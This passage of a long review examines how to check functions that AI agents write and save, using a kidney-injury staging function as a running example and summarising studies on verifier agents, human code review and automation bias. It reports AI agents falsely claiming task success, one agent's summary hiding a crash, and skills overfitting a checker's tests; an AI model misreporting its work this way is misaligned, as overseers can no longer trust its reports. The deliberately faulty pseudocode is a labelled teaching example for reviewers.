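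The blinded review is good evidence that pyAKI applies its rules more reliably than a tired physician does, but weaker evidence that the rules are right. pyAKI's table assigns stage 3 at a creatinine of 4 mg/dL or more "irrespective of baseline", which seems to include patients with stable chronic kidney disease. If the physicians read this criterion the same way, the reviewers had no disagreement to resolve. The physicians and pyAKI did agree on the absolute creatinine criterion at every hour. Two agents built on the same model are even more likely to share a misreading, because independent runs can repeat the same error.

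A second implementation can also reduce the time spent on labelling. Suppose two versions agree on 940 of 1,000 patients. Two specialists could each review the 60 disagreements and a random 100 of the rest. At five minutes per record, that takes them 27 hours in total, compared with 167 for all 1,000 patients. If they find no errors among the 100, the error rate where the versions agree is probably below 3%.

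### TEAL: judging a tool by a second attempt

All these checks require someone to know what the function should compute. Yang and colleagues wanted to build a tool library for any large collection of files, without correct answers or a specification for each tool. To determine whether to keep a tool, their system, TEAL, has an agent repeat its work using that tool.

The agent that answers questions is called the Worker, and five others build its library. An Explorer inspects the files without seeing any questions and proposes tools that an expert might prepare, such as a searchable catalogue. A Critic reads the records of the Worker's attempts and proposes changes where the Worker wasted steps or made mistakes. A Toolsmith writes the code and unit tests, and a Skill Writer updates the instructions for using the tools. The Worker then repeats the questions that led to each change, and the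 system makes three checks:

1. Did the Worker use the tool? If not, the Skill Writer revises the instructions and the Worker tries again.
2. Did the Worker still finish? The rerun fails if it gives no answer where the first attempt gave one, or if it takes too many extra steps. The allowance is two steps or 20% of the original number, whichever is larger, so a 15-step attempt may grow to 18.
3. If the answer changed, does the evidence support the new one? The fifth agent, an Analyst, compares the two attempts. It checks, for example, whether the final number appears in a tool's output or the Worker merely asserted it. The rerun fails only if the evidence favours the old answer.

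A change stays in the library if at least one rerun passes all three checks. Otherwise, the system allows one round of repair before undoing the change.

Yang and colleagues tested the finished libraries on 53 questions from KramaBench, which covers six fields from archaeology to law, and 80 from LakeQA, which draws on 4,180 tables. The system had not seen any of these questions. The Worker in the main comparison was Claude Sonnet 5, with at most 15 steps per question. They also tested ISE, an existing method that keeps every tool that runs without an error, and two versions of TEAL that received answers while building the library.

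| Accuracy, average of three runs | KramaBench | LakeQA |
|---|---|---|
| No library | 63.2% | 35.8% |
| ISE | 66.8% | 25.8% |
| TEAL | 72.5% | 57.5% |
| TEAL with the true answers | 72.7% | not reported |
| TEAL with full solutions | 75.6% | not reported |

On LakeQA, the Worker did worse with the library from ISE than with no library. One tool in the library searched the files line by line. ISE had kept this tool after one successful run on a simple search, but in the final test 121 of its 126 calls timed out, and the Worker ran out of steps before it could answer. TEAL's second check is designed to catch this kind of fault.

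Three other models also did better with TEAL at 15 steps, although the gain for Claude Opus 4.8 was only about 5 points on each benchmark. A library built from 50 questions invented by a model worked about as well as one built from real questions, so a research group could build one before anyone had asked a question.

Much of the benefit came from saving steps. With 30 steps and no library, Sonnet 5 scored 75.7% on KramaBench and 59.6% on LakeQA, slightly more than with 15 steps and a library. With 30 steps and a library, it scored 78.5% and 68.3%. These libraries were built under tighter step limits. With a LakeQA library built under a 30-step limit, it scored only 64.2%, and some libraries built under loose limits led to lower scores than having no library. Yang and colleagues explain that an agent with plenty of steps can usually finish without a tool, so a rerun doesn't show whether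 the tool is useful. A hospital that copied the method would have to limit its agent's steps during training for the reruns to show which tools are useful.

### What a rerun cannot show

Yang and colleagues conclude from the fourth row of the table that their checks already provide the feedback that true answers would. The result is consistent with this, but it comes from one model and 53 test questions, and scores varied by about three points between runs. True answers could have raised scores by a few points without the experiment detecting it. The three-point gain from full solutions is also uncertain, because it is no larger than this variation.

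The tools show more clearly what a solution can add. When the system had full worked solutions, it wrote a tool that joined tables on both state and metropolitan area and matched names that differed only in punctuation. Without them, it wrote a tool that only standardised state names. An agent can detect a mistake from the correct answer alone, but a worked solution also gives it the method. For kidney injury, the clinicians' written definition is the equivalent of a worked solution.

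The third check works well when one answer has no basis. One LakeQA question asked for the 2018 violent crime rate in a New York county. In one attempt without the library, the Worker searched for the right row, found nothing, ran out of steps and wrote 421.8 anyway. With the library, a database query returned the correct rate, 359.8. An Analyst comparing these two attempts would easily choose the second answer.

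For a kidney-injury rate, both answers could have equally good support, since each number appears in a program's output. Suppose the Worker's fresh code leaves out patients with no baseline, while a new function counts them as uninjured and so gives a lower rate. The Analyst, a language model, might notice the difference in method, but if it finds the evidence inconclusive, the rerun passes. If the fresh code had made the same mistake as the function, the answer wouldn't change and the third check wouldn't apply.

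Accepting a tool after one good rerun also makes it easier for a bad one to pass. If a faulty tool has a 30% chance of passing each rerun and the Worker repeats five questions, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, assuming the reruns are independent. Requiring all five to pass would reduce this to 0.2%, but would also reject many useful tools. Yang and colleagues accept this risk to get higher average accuracy, but a research group publishing a result from one function has more reason to be strict.

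The most popular tools also differed from the kidney function in that they mainly helped the Worker find data. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, the Worker consulted the LakeQA catalogue in 97% of its attempts. If a catalogue points to the wrong table, the agent can notice the mistake by looking at the table. An unsuitable definition inside a function that returns a single number is much harder to notice.

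TEAL's accuracy figures come from benchmarks with answer keys, where each question has one accepted answer. In that setting, a library built without the answers can improve accuracy on average. A group with no answers could follow the same procedure, but it could not measure whether its own library had helped.

### Who does the checking

An agent's claim that it has succeeded can be very unreliable. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026) gave agents 35 tasks that each required installing a program that looks for bugs or measures performance, then running it on another piece of software. The researchers reran each agent's work and compared the output with their own reference results. Some agents had claimed success after displaying the program's help message or running it on a toy example.

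| Agent and model | Success according to the agent | Success verified by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5-nano | 100% | 9% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 57% |
| RAG-Agent, GPT-5-mini | 98% | 6% |
| ExecutionAgent, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 77% |
| AnalysisAgent, Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 94% |

The first column of percentages averages three runs and the second comes from one run, so small differences mean little. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Current models may overstate their success less often, but the table is reason enough to measure how reliable an agent's verdict is before accepting it.

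Bouzenia and colleagues built AnalysisAgent, which includes a judge that must approve the work before the agent can stop. The judge uses the same model as the agent, but in a separate session with access to the commands and output files and not the agent's reasoning. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the agent completed 31 of the 35 tasks with the judge and 24 without it. It wrongly claimed success on three tasks in each case. The judge therefore helped mainly by sending the agent back to work, rather than by making its final claims more trustworthy. Using a different model as the judge gave 28 successes. One run per version isn't enough to show that the same model is a better choice, but the results suggest that the information the judge gets may matter more than the model it uses.

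*OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes skills for a task without any feedback from the real tests. A separate checking session writes up to 60 tests of its own, using facts it can check independently, such as the number of rows in a public dataset or the result of a calculation small enough to do by hand. This session can read the output files, but not the code or reasoning that produced them.

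With Claude Opus 4.6, the complete system raised the average score on SkillsBench from 25.5% to 43.6%, but the checker's verdicts were not very accurate. About 49% of the 84 tasks earned credit on the hidden tests, compared with 57% of those the checker had approved and 31% of those it had rejected. Approved tasks were therefore only 8 percentage points more likely to earn credit than tasks overall. Of the 25 tasks the checker wrongly approved, 12 were near misses, 11 were partly right (for example, a well-formed file with incorrect numbers), and two were completely wrong, including a chemistry task that the checker lacked the knowledge to test.

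Even an inaccurate checker can improve the skills an agent uses. On SocialMaze, a benchmark of social reasoning, an agent scored 74.5% using skills written without outside research or a checker. Adding the checker raised the score to 80.8%, but the agent scored 81.6% with no skills, so the checker mostly offset the harm the skills had done. With both outside research and the checker, the score was 82.7%. Allowing more than three rounds of revision lowered it, to 79.9% with up to five rounds and 78.0% with up to ten. Yan and colleagues suspect that the skills began to overfit the checker's tests, much as a function can overfit development data.

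*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. Its system passed 71.1% of SkillsBench tasks with a separate checker and 41.1% without one. An agent that read the background material and attempted the tasks directly passed 42.4%, so revising skills without the checker's detailed feedback brought no improvement. However, the system had some information about the right answers. Whenever the checker approved a skill, the benchmark's hidden tests returned a pass or fail, up to five times per task. Because the final score uses the same tests, 71.1% is closer to a development score than a held-out one. Each version without the checker was also run only once.

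In one task, an agent had to find a planet's orbital period from measurements of a star's brightness, and a checker recomputed the answer. At first, the checker accepted any period within 1% of its own estimate, so it approved an answer that was not precise enough for the hidden tests. Later, it rejected a period of 3.24156 days because its own calculation gave 3.24158. The agent had used the more realistic model, and its answer was the accurate one. A checker's calculation is only a second implementation, so when it disagrees with the function, someone has to find out which is wrong.

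### Separate checks and expert knowledge

*Towards Fully Automated Medical Imaging Code Generation via Validation-Based Context Engineering* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoMedImg, a system that writes complete programs for tasks such as outlining organs in CT scans. All checking happens in a separate layer. One agent checks the description of the data and the design before any coding starts. Another runs standard tools that look for errors in the code, then writes 30 to 40 tests for each part. Finally, it tests the assembled program, because parts that work separately may not fit together. For example, one part might label its output "image" when the next needs an input labelled "data".

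The researchers removed each component in turn and measured the effect across six datasets. Without the tests that run each part, people had to step in 3.5 more times per task on average, and performance fell by 4.5%. Without the collection of expert knowledge about medical images, they had to step in only 0.33 more times, but performance fell by 13.7%. In the second case, all the checks were still in place and the code usually ran, but it made mistakes such as resizing a scan without preserving its physical scale. The tests mainly caught code that didn't work and missed many of the errors that didn't stop it from running.

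A version in which one agent both wrote and checked the code, with the same knowledge and tests, performed 10.2% worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute this partly to *self-validation bias*, meaning that the agent sometimes applied the checking criteria while writing the code and then merely confirmed its own decisions. But the single agent also had to discard earlier results when its context filled up, so the 10.2% gap doesn't measure the effect of independent checking alone. All the scores are also somewhat optimistic, because each version's score is the best of three runs.

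For the kidney function, a hospital could give a separate agent the clinicians' written definition, the patient records and the function's output, but not its code. That agent could write its own version and test the rules about units, rising values and later records. Clinicians would then review the patients on whom the two versions disagree, and a random sample of the others. If the definition doesn't say how to handle patients with no baseline, the clinicians should decide that before either agent starts, because if both agents make the same assumption, their versions won't disagree about those patients.

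## What a human reviewer has to read, and what review catches

Two agents that misread a definition in the same way will write functions that agree, and an acceptance test on 400 patients can miss an error that affects one patient in a thousand. A person who reads the code can catch both kinds of mistake. But people tend to check an agent's results rather than its code, and some serious errors don't show up in the results.

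In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), Wu, Fu and colleagues tested an agent on a published study of 7,802 eyes with neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The original researchers had released their data and analysis script, so Wu and colleagues had a reference for every number. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three modes: Chat, which can't run scripts on its own; Code, which writes and runs them; and Cowork, which has the most freedom to choose its methods.

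There were 27 independent runs, three for each combination of mode and task. In nine, the agent only proposed research questions. In another nine, it received three outcomes to study, such as the time until an eye could read 70 letters on a standard chart, and had to write and carry out an analysis plan. In the last nine, it received a written plan drawn from the original study. One of these failed completely, which left 17 sets of results from the 18 runs that involved an analysis.

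### The same mistake in separate sessions

| Error | Reference | Agent's result | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict inequality in an eligibility rule | 5,978 eyes | 5,794 eyes | 7 of the 9 that wrote their own plan |
| Model includes a variable the plan excluded | Left out | Included | All 8 completed runs with a written plan |
| Effect of vision given per letter instead of per five letters | 1.434 | 1.075 | 5 of the 9 that wrote their own plan |
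| Follow-up split into too many intervals | 35,949 rows, concordance 0.749 | 83,088 rows, concordance 0.867 | 1 |

All six Chat and Code runs that wrote their own plan, and one of the three Cowork runs, left out the same 184 eyes. These eyes were exactly on the boundary of an eligibility rule, and the reference includes them. The omission was not visible in the headline results, since the median time to reach 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run.

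The written plan corrected the eligibility rule in nearly every run but led to a different error. The plan included an instruction to leave the number of injections out of the statistical model, along with the reason, but the agent put it in anyway. In four of the eight runs, this moved the main estimate, a hazard ratio, from the reference value of 1.434 to between 1.22 and 1.26. In the other four, the estimate was within 0.004 of the reference, so a reviewer who compared only that number would have approved a model that broke the plan.

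In the run with too many intervals, the agent used Python instead of R. Concordance measures how often a model ranks two cases in the right order, so 0.867 looks like an improvement on 0.749. The same run reversed the direction of another effect, and the agent confidently explained the reversed result as a paradox in its summary.

Good plans did not reliably lead to good code. The most precise plan specified that vision be treated as a number, in steps of five letters. The script treated it as a set of categories and crashed, and the agent described a corrected rerun in its summary without mentioning the crash. The least specific plan led to code that got the number of eyes right. Nine plans are too few to establish a pattern, but they do show that a reviewer who has approved a plan still needs to read the code.

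For a library, the most important result is that seven of the nine runs made the same error. A hospital that kept the most common answer from those runs would have chosen the function that loses 184 eyes. Agreement between runs of the same model is therefore weak evidence that a function is correct. A reviewer has to read the model formula and the eligibility rules, and count the rows.

Agreement with published results can mislead too. In *Standardizing RNA-seq Analysis of Fungal Pathogens Using BRC-Analytics and Agentic AI* (Nekrutenko, Callan and colleagues, 2025), an agent had to match genes between two versions of a fungus's genome. It proposed pairing the genes whose activity had changed by the most similar amounts. Because this method selected pairs for agreement, the new results matched the published ones almost perfectly (R² = 0.9996), even though only two of the 203 pairs were correct.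 Only a comparison with the official list of matching genes revealed the errors. Using that list gave a lower R² of 0.94.

Wu and colleagues studied one agent on one dataset that had already been cleaned. The agent wrote new code in every run, so the study shows what kinds of mistakes to expect in a saved function but not how often a library would contain them. Newer models may make fewer mistakes. In this study, the agent's code produced a count of 5,794 eyes even though its model, Sonnet 4.6, could give the published figure of 5,978 when asked directly.

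### Reading one function line by line

Suppose a hospital's clinicians have written this definition:

> Stage each adult admission from creatinine, using the usual ratios and thresholds. The baseline is the most recent result from 8 to 365 days before admission. Include results at the exact times of arrival and discharge. Measure each rise from an earlier value to a later one. With no baseline, return "injury, stage unknown" if creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, and "unknown" otherwise. Exclude patients on long-term dialysis.

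An agent submits the following function, which avoids the faults of the first draft:

```
 1  function stage_kidney_injury(patient, admission):
 2      labs = results with a creatinine code and
 3             admission.start < time < admission.end
 4      labs = labs whose value is a number
 5      for labs above 20: divide by 88.4          # µmol/L to mg/dL
 6      earlier = results from the 365 days before admission
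 7      if earlier is empty: return "unknown"
 8      baseline = median(earlier)
 9      ratio = highest(labs) / baseline
10      rise = highest minus lowest value in any 48 hours
11      injured = ratio >= 1.5 or rise >= 0.299    # allows for rounding
12      if ratio >= 3.0 or (injured and highest(labs) >= 4.0): return 3
13      if ratio >= 2.0: return 2
14      if injured: return 1
15      return 0
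```

The function looks reasonable and would stage many patients correctly. A reviewer can test each line by inventing a patient for whom it would give the wrong answer:

| What to check | Line | Fault | Patient who gets a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 8 | Uses the median of earlier results, not the most recent | Earlier results of 0.9 and then 0.7, peak of 1.4: stage 1 instead of 2 |
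| Boundaries | 3 | Drops a result timed at the exact minute of arrival | Baseline 1.0, 1.1 on arrival, 1.4 forty hours later: no injury instead of stage 1 |
| Units | 5–6 | Converts results from this admission but not earlier ones | Baseline stored as 62 µmol/L, creatinine rises from 0.7 to 2.2 mg/dL in three days: stage 1 instead of 3 |
| Time windows | 6 | Accepts a baseline from the week before admission | Already ill two days before arrival, so the baseline is too high and the stage too low |
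| Time windows | 10 | Counts a fall as a rise | Baseline 1.1, creatinine falls from 1.5 to 1.1 in a day: stage 1 instead of no injury |
| Missing data | 4 | Drops results stored as text, such as ">15.0" | Severe kidney failure: the highest result disappears |
| Missing data | 7 | Stops before checking for a 48-hour rise | No baseline, creatinine rises from 1.0 to 3.0 in a day: "unknown" instead of an injury |
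| Exclusions | None | Nothing removes patients on long-term dialysis | Creatinine climbs from 5 to 7 between dialysis sessions: stage 3 instead of excluded |

The last fault is the easiest to miss because there is no line to read. The reviewer therefore has to go through the function twice. The first time, they take each sentence of the definition and look for the line that implements it. No line mentions dialysis or checks that the patient is an adult. The second time, they take each line and look for the sentence that justifies it. No sentence in the definition justifies treating values above 20 as µmol/L. The agent guessed the unit, although the laboratory table may well have a column for it.

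Next, the reviewer should see how many patients and results remain after each step. Suppose 990 of 1,000 admissions have a creatinine result during the stay, but only 943 still have one after line 3. A time window that covers the whole stay shouldn't remove the other 47. Checking a few of them would show that the patient's only blood test had the same timestamp as their arrival. The number of rows also shouldn't increase without a reason. If joining two tables raises it from 8,400 to 21,300, the join has probably duplicated results, and an average or count calculated from them would be wrong.

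Diagnostics come last, and for this function they could include the number of patients in each stage, the share with an "unknown" result, and a list of the most extreme ratios, where errors in units tend to show up. A function that fits a statistical model also needs checks of the model's assumptions. Wu and colleagues found that the published script lacked these checks. It did not account for two eyes belonging to the same patient, and several variables violated the assumption that their effect stays constant over time. The agents repeated the omission, and none tested that assumption until asked. When Wu and colleagues explicitly requested diagnostics, the agents ran them in 17 of 18 runs. The request to the agent should therefore list the diagnostics the reviewer wants to see.

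The reviewer should also read the agent's tests. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of a codebase written entirely by AI, examined 105 occasions on which Claude wrote code. Fifteen introduced errors, which Claude later corrected. Eight of the errors were in the tests and four were in the code. In the other three cases, the code was right but Claude had not updated the tests to match. A test that expects the wrong result can make a correct function fail, and the agent may then break the function while trying to fix it.

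An AI reviewer can do a first pass. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook boundary errors planted in short functions, such as a wrong leap-year rule. AI models without the specification found errors that required knowledge of the field between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the error and the model. Without the clinicians' definition, an AI reviewer might question the strict inequality in line 3 but, like a human reviewer, could not determine that this hospital wants the most recent baseline.

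### How many errors reviewers find

People find errors most easily in code they wrote themselves. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 students, academic staff and professional developers each wrote one short program alone and another with a language model. The researchers then planted four errors in each program, and five in a third that the participants had never seen.

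| Program | Errors found | Average time | Marks that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Written with a language model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

These results may favor having the person who directed the agent also review its function, but the experiment did not test whether people notice their own misunderstandings, because the researchers planted the errors after the participants had finished. An analyst who told the agent to use the wrong baseline would find nothing odd in line 8. A second reader will be slower and raise more false alarms, but is less likely to share the first person's assumptions.

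The participants in that experiment also knew that the code contained errors, and reviewers do much worse when they don't know this. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six Python tasks with an agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's function contained a silent defect that passed the checks provided, which the instructions warned covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

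In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the checks provided, but in 23 they did only something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One function was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed this, but testing another bill without refunds would not have. Similarly, the kidney-staging function gives the correct stage for a patient with one earlier result in the right units and a steady rise in creatinine, so testing more patients like that reveals none of its eight faults.

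In 35 cases, participants produced a result that exposed the defect, but in five of these they didn't realise what it meant.

The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, although these groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so a clinician who uses agents every day may still need a programmer to read the code.

Adding a second reviewer helps less than you would expect from the averages. The share of participants who fixed a defect ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. Two independent reviewers would catch 1 − 0.25², or 94%, of defects like the easiest one, but only 1 − 0.92², or 15%, of those like the hardest. For the hardest errors, a different kind of check, such as comparing the function with a second implementation, will probably help more than a second reviewer.

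Careful review takes time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the difference was time spent on the repair. Attention may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the evidence is weak, but a reviewer who has just approved ten good functions in a row is in a similar position to that group.

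The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, and notes that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. A hospital can control the last two. It can also measure the bias by occasionally planting a known fault in a function before review and removing it afterwards. If reviewers find only four out of ten planted faults, their approval is weak evidence that a function is correct, and the hospital should change how they review.

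Many researchers have no formal review process. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 researchers' accounts of how they had checked AI output for a programming task. Just over half (52.8%) mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person. Researchers who described more checks were not reliably more confident in their evaluation. Confidence depended more on how much they trusted the tool and themselves. The accounts date from mid-2025 and cover only what people chose to mention, so the true figures for testing and review may be higher.

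### What to show the reviewer

An agent's summary is a poor basis for approval. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals plain-language explanations of AI data analyses. They repeatedly warned the participants that the AI often made mistakes, and offered a bonus for finding them. The participants still missed flaws serious enough to cause bad decisions, and they were worse at noticing what an analysis had left out than what it had got wrong. Most didn't notice that an analysis of sales peaks ignored holidays, even though they worked in the field.

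Breaking an explanation into separate steps helped people notice one obvious flaw, which was that an analysis meant to cover a range of prices tried only one. Five of ten people noticed it in the original text, compared with eight of nine in the version with steps and four of nine when the steps came with technical alternatives. The groups were small and the model that wrote the analyses is old, but the results suggest giving clinicians a short list of decisions to approve, with little technical detail.

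Scientists also want to see the data. Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, watched ten biologists analyse their own tissue images with an agent called Claude Science. The biologists consulted images on 101 occasions and code on 31. About half of the inspections were brief glances. All ten said that an explanation and code would not be enough for them to trust a result they couldn't see. The agent gave them only static pictures, and four opened the data in a separate image viewer to look properly. The researchers did not judge whether the analyses were correct, so the study shows what experts look at but not whether looking finds errors.

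For the kidney function, the equivalent of the tissue image is a chart of one patient's creatinine over time, with the baseline, time window and stage marked. A clinician can see from it whether the function has ignored the arrival value or treated a recovery as an injury. Reviewing twenty charts would take perhaps half an hour. Random patients would mostly be easy cases, so it is better to pick patients who are just above or below a threshold, who have unusual units or missing baselines, or on whom two versions of the function disagree.

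The reviewer should also see the original request. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. Humans had written all of the code, but some of it was labelled as written by a language model. The label included the prompt, which 14 participants used in their review, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. People spent up to 60% longer looking at the labelled code, but their eye movements suggested that they read it no more thoroughly. The study did not measure how many errors they found. Labelling a function as agent-written is useful for the record, but there is no evidence yet that it improves a review.

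### Must a person approve every function?

Wu and colleagues want mandatory expert verification of agents' analyses. The case for this is stronger for saved functions than for fresh code, because one careful reading protects every later use. Review also takes little time compared with the rest of the work. If a programmer and a clinician each spend two hours on the kidney function, that adds four hours to the 167 that specialists spent labelling its test patients.

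Nobody can be sure in advance which functions are harmless, either. A function that only collects creatinine values looks routine, but if it drops the arrival value, every function that uses its output will be wrong. And if human review isn't compulsory, it may not happen. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had experts assess AI reviews of scientific papers. One scientist it quotes praised an AI for finding a possible error in a paper's code and remarked that a "human reviewer would not open up the raw code".

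The opposing argument is that human reviewers can't keep up, and that approval without real scrutiny creates false confidence. The best evidence is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. The number of code changes more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half.

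| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes reviewed automatically | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Requiring a person to approve every change would probably have produced more of these silent approvals. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. Ahn (2026) makes a similar argument about medicine in a narrative review, *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*: the evidence and oversight an agent needs should depend on what it is allowed to do. For example, an agent that chooses between approved calculators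 needs less of both than one that writes orders for patients.

The company's figures on reversals are weak evidence that less human review does no harm to clinical functions. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise with less review, but developers reverse a change only when someone notices a problem. Faulty software often crashes or annoys its users, whereas a function that returns stage 1 instead of stage 2 does neither.

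The disagreement also depends on how many functions there are. At four hours each, reviewing the 63 functions in a library the size of CodeClinic's would take one person 252 hours, or about six weeks. Reviewing all 776 files that the desktop agent in *CUAWright* created would take 3,104 hours, or nearly two working years, and the agent used most of those files no more than once. People can read all the important functions if a hospital saves only the ones it needs, but no review policy will work well if the hospital lets the agent save everything.

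### Who approves what

A reasonable compromise is to require human approval for every function that produces a reported result or affects a patient, and to check a sample of the rest.

| Use | Who approves | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| **Private helper**, such as a function that formats one analyst's charts | Automated checks; a person reads a random sample each month | Code, tests and a list of the analyses that called it |
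| **Shared exploration**, such as a search for laboratory codes | An analyst who did not direct the agent | Also the original request, patient and row counts after each step, and several worked examples |
| **Reported result**, such as the monthly kidney-injury rate | A programmer or statistician who reads every line, and a clinician who approves every choice in the definition | Also the definition beside the code, held-out results by subgroup and severity, diagnostics, and charts of borderline patients |
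| **Care of individual patients**, such as a stage shown at the bedside | The same two people, working separately, and whoever is responsible for clinical safety | Also results from a silent trial, in which the function runs on current patients but staff don't see its output |

A function behind a reported result needs approval from both a programmer and a clinician. The programmer can tell that line 8 calculates a median, and the clinician knows that it should use the most recent value. Each should write down what they checked, including at least one invented patient whose data would expose a likely fault, because a reviewer who hasn't read the code would find this harder than ticking a box.

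A function needs the level of approval that its most demanding use requires, including its use by other functions. The function that collects creatinine values might start as shared exploration, but once the monthly report depends on it, it needs the same review as the report. The library's software should enforce this by blocking calls to functions with a lower level of approval than the caller, since people will forget to check.

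The monthly sample shows whether the lowest level is too lenient. If a reviewer reads 30 randomly chosen helpers and finds no serious faults, probably fewer than 10% of helpers have a serious fault that the reviewer would recognise. If the reviewer finds three, the hospital should read the rest, or delete them and let the agent write new code.

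## Reusing saved functions: scope, versions and errors that spread

Once a hospital has approved a function, later analyses can call it without anyone reading the code again. This saves work, but it also makes the hospital responsible for every result that depends on the function, including results nobody had in mind when they approved it.

### One error or fifty

Suppose a hospital runs 50 analyses of kidney injury, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the agent writes fresh code every time and the errors are independent, about five will be wrong. If all 50 call one saved function with the same 10% chance of error, the average is still five, but there is a 90% chance that the function spoils none of them and a 10% chance that it spoils all 50.

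The difference matters most when someone combines the results. Suppose each wrong analysis overstates the injury rate by 10 percentage points. The average of 50 analyses is then 1 point too high if five are wrong, and 10 points too high if all 50 are.

This comparison makes fresh code look better than it is, because its errors are not independent either. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and recorded the inputs on which the others failed. In 66% of pairs, the two programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than chance would explain. On unusual inputs, such as the largest values allowed, the figure was 72%. Taking the majority answer of five programs gave only 44% of the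 improvement that independent errors would have allowed. When all five came from the same model, as they would in a hospital with one agent, it gave 24%.

Clinical definitions leave more room for a shared misreading than contest problems, which state exactly what a program must do. In the eye-disease study, seven of nine separate runs dropped the same 184 eyes. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

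The middle row of this table shows what happens if half of the risk is shared, with a 5% chance that the model misreads the definition in all the analyses and, if it doesn't, a 5.3% chance of a separate error in each.

| | Average number wrong | Chance that none is wrong | Chance that all 50 are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh code, independent errors | 5 | 0.5% | Practically zero |
| Fresh code, half of the risk shared | 5 | 6% | 5% |
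| One saved function | 5 | 90% | 10% |

A shared error is also easier to find and fix. If each person who uses a wrong result has a 5% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one of 50 people notices a fault in the saved function is 92%. One correction then fixes the code for all 50 analyses, though the hospital still has to know which analyses to rerun. With fresh code written independently for each analysis, about five people get a wrong result. The chance that any of them notices is 23%, and finding one faulty script does not reveal the other four. These figures overstate the saved function's advantage, because people often notice errors by comparing results, and results from the same faulty function all agree.

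Testing can matter more than either argument. A hospital can test and review one function thoroughly, but not 50 scripts. If this cuts the function's chance of being wrong to 2%, the average number of wrong analyses falls from five to one. There is still a 2% chance that all 50 are wrong, so the hospital needs a way to trace and correct them.

### Functions that depend on each other

A patient's kidney-injury stage might depend on five functions, each using the output of the one before:

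```
find_creatinine → convert_units → remove_duplicates
                → choose_baseline → stage_kidney_injury
```

If an analysis chains five saved functions, each function is right for 95% of patients, and their errors are independent, then all five are right for 0.95⁵, or 77%, of patients. Every function would pass an acceptance test that requires 90%, but the chain could fail it. For all five to be right for 95% of patients, each would have to be right for about 99%.

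Whether the errors are independent matters less here than it did for the 50 analyses. All five functions are right for 75% of patients if no patient is affected by more than one error, and for 95% if the errors always affect the same patients. Some errors also do no harm. For example, a duplicate result left in the data doesn't change the patient's highest value.

However, the chain can fail even when each function passes its own tests. If someone changes `convert_units` to return µmol/L and `stage_kidney_injury` still expects mg/dL, nearly every patient will appear to be in stage 3. *SkillOps* (2026), which describes a maintenance system for skill libraries, calls such problems *skill technical debt*. The term covers mismatched interfaces, duplicated skills, missing tests and outdated code, which make the library less reliable even when they don't break any single skill. The hospital should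 therefore test the whole chain against the specialists' stages, and take most care over functions that many others call.

### Reuse outside the tested scope

Agents often use saved material for tasks other than the one it was created for. In *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026), an agent built 27 skills for the image editor GIMP, and 43% of its recorded skill calls retrieved a skill created for a different task. The log records which skill the agent opened but doesn't show whether the agent followed it.

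Reusing saved functions can reduce accuracy. According to *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), a skill for handling PDF files lost 4.8 to 7.5 points when an agent developed it in one professional role and used it in another.

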